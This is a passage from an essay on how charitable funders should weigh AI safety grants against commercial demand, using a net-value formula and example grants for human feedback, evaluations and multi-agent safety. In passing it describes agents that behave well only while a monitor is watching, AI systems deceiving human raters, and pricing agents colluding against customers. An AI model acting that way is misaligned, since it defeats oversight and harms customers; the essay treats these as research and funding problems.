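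Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, described how taking the waste argument too far can delay work. His own projects had waited weeks or months while two funders each asked why the other wasn't paying, because both wanted to avoid replacing someone else's money. A funder who declines the cheating detector because a payment company might pay for it should therefore set a date to check whether the company has. Chen suggested that large donors could instead promise to buy good results after the work is done, leaving early investors to take the risk. Donors would then create demand for safety benefits that customers ignore, though he acknowledged that judging the results would take skilled staff.

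A more serious worry is that revenue will draw safety companies away from the most severe risks. AE Studio acknowledged in 2024 that customer-focused companies might build methods that work on current models but fail on stronger ones. But it argued that researchers could probably detect these failures and use them as evidence, and that repeated improvements might make a weak method robust.

Customer demand is a useful guide to failures that people can see and survive. But suppose a start-up sells a monitor that catches 99% of the fraud its customers' agents attempt. A later agent might recognise the monitor and behave well until it has a chance to do serious damage. Until then, the start-up would keep selling well, and its customers would have no reason to ask for anything better. AE Studio recognised part of this problem when it noted that relying on customers ties a company to society's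 perception of reality instead of to reality itself.

### Tests that companies do not control

Safety evaluations are the clearest case of work that companies want but that may still need outside funding, because a company and any evaluator it hires both have reasons to prefer easy tests. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may have harmless reasons to design its own tests, since it knows technical details that outsiders can't see and can fit the tests into its normal work. But they compare hired evaluators to auditors, who have sometimes been too lenient with the firms that pay them.

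A grant can pay an evaluator who doesn't need the company's business. Even if the evaluator runs only as many tests as the company would, the results are worth more because the evaluator would have published bad ones too. So a_S can be high even in a field where companies spend heavily. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the head of Coefficient Giving called guardrails for AI a natural role for philanthropy, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

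Charitable money isn't fully independent of AI companies either. The same article cites an estimate that the planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives. The OpenAI Foundation, which planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's founders runs the foundation's work on AI resilience. Coefficient Giving also has investments in AI (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

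A donor with shares in an AI company could lose money if a grantee published a damaging evaluation of the company's models. This conflict of interest is usually weaker than the one an evaluator faces when it could lose its only client, especially if the donor cannot choose the tests or delay the results. But an evaluator funded entirely by people who got rich from one company should probably find another source of money before it tests that company's models.

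### Speed, publication and hidden failures

A grant can also get work that companies want done sooner. Obvious gaps in a market sometimes go unfilled for years. People were buying things online in the 1990s, but Stripe, which made it much easier for software developers to take payments, didn't start until 2010. If companies will want a safety tool once their agents are in wide use, an early grant could have it ready when they need it. However, the funder has to know what is causing the delay. A small grant may be enough for a team that only needs money for a prototype, like the energy start-ups in Howell's study, but money won't help much if the models the tool is meant for don't exist yet.

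A separate benefit of funding work that companies want is that the funder can make open publication a condition of the grant. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on honesty but thought they might keep the results private, since reliable answers are a commercial advantage. If attackers could learn from a published defence, the funder may do better to require the team to share its method confidentially with all the major developers.

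The remaining case is a severe failure that customers don't notice in time. One day in 2010, interactions between trading programs helped to briefly erase about a trillion dollars from the value of the American stock market. A bank could have tested its own program carefully and still missed the danger, because it came from many programs interacting. Other failures are too rare to appear in tests. If an AI agent causes a disaster once in ten million tasks, a company that tests it on ten thousand will probably see none, but at a million tasks a day the agent will cause one about every ten days. Customers want such failures prevented, but they can't tell which company has done it, so they have little reason to pay more for the safer agent.

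### What the large funders did

A rule against funding work that companies want would have excluded some of the topics that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, most wanted to fund in 2025. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it set aside about $40 million over five months for proposals in 21 areas. It starred eight favourites, including jailbreaks, which every company that sells a chatbot wants to prevent. It set a high bar for three areas: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Companies probably had less immediate use for these three than for most of the others, so a funder who followed the rule strictly might have reversed the two lists.

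Open Philanthropy said its choices leaned towards areas its own evaluators knew well and were not a ranking of areas by objective importance. Grantmakers can judge a proposal better when they understand the field. This can justify a high bar for speculative work, even when nobody else will fund it.

The starred topic was also narrower than the word "jailbreaks" suggests. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to find inputs that make an AI agent competently pursue goals its developers had clearly tried to prevent, especially inputs that could arise naturally during the agent's work. A company worried about its reputation might concentrate on users who trick a chatbot into writing something offensive. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding work that companies might neglect, even though the wider field was commercially popular. Another starred area was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too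 rare to find by random sampling, such as a disaster that happens once in ten million tasks.

Since taking its new name, Coefficient Giving has come closer to the demand rule in at least one programme. *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, looks for founders who will pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own". A staff member's post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, mentions systems for reporting AI incidents, ways for companies or countries to defuse a crisis, and technology for verifying treaties. Coefficient Giving sometimes plans such an organisation first, then finds someone to run it and persuades them to accept the money. The additional share should be high when the organisation would not exist without the funder, but finding founders takes much more staff time than reading applications.

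Coefficient Giving also thinks that many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. If a researcher leaves a company to do the same work with a grant, charity may be paying for research that the company was already funding. The grant then adds value only if it makes the researcher more independent, leads to more publication or allows a better choice of problem.

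A funder can still support work that companies want. Coefficient Giving's technical team assesses possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, MATS's advertisement for a training placement there. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its work on control. Companies have since taken up control, but a laboratory can still add a great deal by developing the next method before they want it.

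The British government gives a different reason for its spending. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* points out that methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones. This is a reason to pay for research that customers don't need yet, but it doesn't rule out work they would buy, which the programme's offer of venture capital is meant to support.

Companies pay for some outside research too. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service to people who study the safety of openly available models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A charity can still add to such a project by paying the researchers' salaries, which the credits don't cover.

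### Estimating the two effects separately

A funder can replace the question of whether companies want a project with separate estimates of the safety and the acceleration that its grant would add. The formula for a grant's effect needs only one more term, R, for the harm a company does with money the grant saves it:

Net value = a_S·S − a_C·H − R − K

To estimate H, the harm from faster capabilities, the funder asks how much the work would add to a model's general abilities. The most direct evidence is a comparison of two copies of a model, like the one suggested earlier for the cheating detector. If the method doesn't exist yet, the funder can ask people who train models whether they would use it to build their next one. The estimate should also account for revenue and for ideas that other developers might take from the paper. It should leave out how likely companies are to do the work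 themselves, because the shares account for that.

The funder then asks who else would do the work, when they would finish, and which part they would leave out. The answers need to be as specific as "this company has assigned three engineers and plans to release a detector in 2029"; "companies are interested" is too vague. The funder should ask people in the companies' product teams as well as the applicants. Other donors matter as much as companies. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. A small donor considering a proposal on debate should ask whether Resolution would fund or carry out the same work.

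The answers can be turned into shares with some simple arithmetic. Suppose the university team would finish the cheating detector two years before the payment company, and dangerous AI is ten years away. In the model where progress gets faster as capabilities rise, the additional share of anything that arrives two years early is 2/10, or 0.2. The share of anything the company would never have done is 1. If the company would leave out 60% of the safety gain and 10% of the acceleration, then:

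a_S = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

a_C = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

If progress is exponential instead, the early arrival makes no lasting difference, and the shares fall to 0.6 and 0.1. The part companies would leave out therefore matters much more than the delay, so the funder should spend more time on it.

R will usually be tiny for a grant to a university, because saving a large AI company £150,000 would speed it up by only minutes a year. R could matter for a very large grant, or for one paid directly to a company. The funder doesn't need to make a separate deduction for the chance that the company cancels its own project, because a_S already measures the difference between the world with and without the grant.

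The opportunity cost, K, can be lower for a project with customers, because the funder may be able to invest in it instead of donating. A funder who expects to get half of the money back gives up only about half as much. However, a share in the profits also gives the funder a reason to care about sales.

Staff time is also part of K. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is about $130,000 per working day. A week of research into who else might build the cheating detector would cost more than the answer is worth, so two phone calls and rough ranges must suffice for a grant of that size. A week would be justified for a grant of $160 million.

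### Three examples

The ranges in the table are illustrative and do not come from any funder or study. They describe a typical grant in each area, on the same scale as before.

| | Improved human feedback | Independent safety evaluations | Multi-agent safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain, S | 4 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 6 to 10 |
| Additional share of the safety gain, a_S | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
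| Harm from faster capabilities, H | 4 to 6 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Additional share of the harm, a_C | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Harm from money saved, R | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Opportunity cost, K | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Net value, worst to best case | −3.2 to −0.6 | −1.7 to +5.0 | −2.8 to +4.7 |
| Net value with every figure at its midpoint | −2.0 | +1.4 | +0.8 |

The worst and best cases assume that every estimate is wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

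The human feedback grant would improve a method companies already use, for example by developing a reward model that needs fewer ratings. Companies have published more on human feedback than on any other area of safety, and they would soon make most such improvements themselves. The grant is not worth making even in the best case, and nearly all of the loss is opportunity cost. Fear of acceleration is a weak reason to refuse it, because the additional harm is at most 1.2 points.

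Other grants in the same area could do much better. Open Philanthropy's call asked for research on when AI systems trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. A company whose customers are happy with its chatbot may not look very hard for answers that please people by deceiving them. If that raised a_S to 0.6 and the other midpoints stayed the same, a grant for this research would be worth about +0.9.

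The evaluation grant would pay an outside team to design difficult tests and publish the results. This work has side effects because evaluators often have to improve a model's performance to find out what it can do. Delaney and colleagues suggest that METR's work on whether AI systems can copy themselves and operate independently may have helped people who build agents. But companies are improving agents anyway, so some of this harm would have happened without METR's work.

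Most of the grant's value depends on the team's independence. At the midpoints, the grant breaks even when a_S is 0.4. If the company could choose the tests or veto publication, a_S might fall to 0.2 and the grant's value to −1.4. The funder should therefore settle the team's access to the model and its right to publish before paying. It should also check whether a government institute is about to run the same tests, because a public evaluator can be independent too.

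Commercial demand varies most within multi-agent safety, where companies want some of the work very much and may want the opposite of the rest. They will pay for agents that cooperate well with customers and suppliers. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists a grant of $150,974 to a researcher at New York University for work on agents that quickly learn the habits and preferences of new teammates. This skill could prevent accidents, but it would also make an agent easier to sell. The foundation funded the research even though it is generally reluctant to support commercially valuable work.

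Collusion is different, because the companies whose agents collude may profit from it. Delaney and colleagues mention signs that fairly simple pricing programs have already kept fuel prices high by colluding. A petrol company has good reason to want a tool that stops other firms' agents from cheating its own, but little reason to want one that reveals when its agent is colluding with a rival's to overcharge drivers.

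The foundation that received the application for the cheating detector could offer the university team a revised grant. The payment company would pay for the part that protects its own transactions, and the £150,000 would fund tests of whether the method also catches agents that work together against outsiders. If the team agreed, a_S would be near the top of its range, and the published results would help the mathematician working on the theory of collusion. If the team wanted the money only for the original detector, the foundation should probably fund the mathematician instead.
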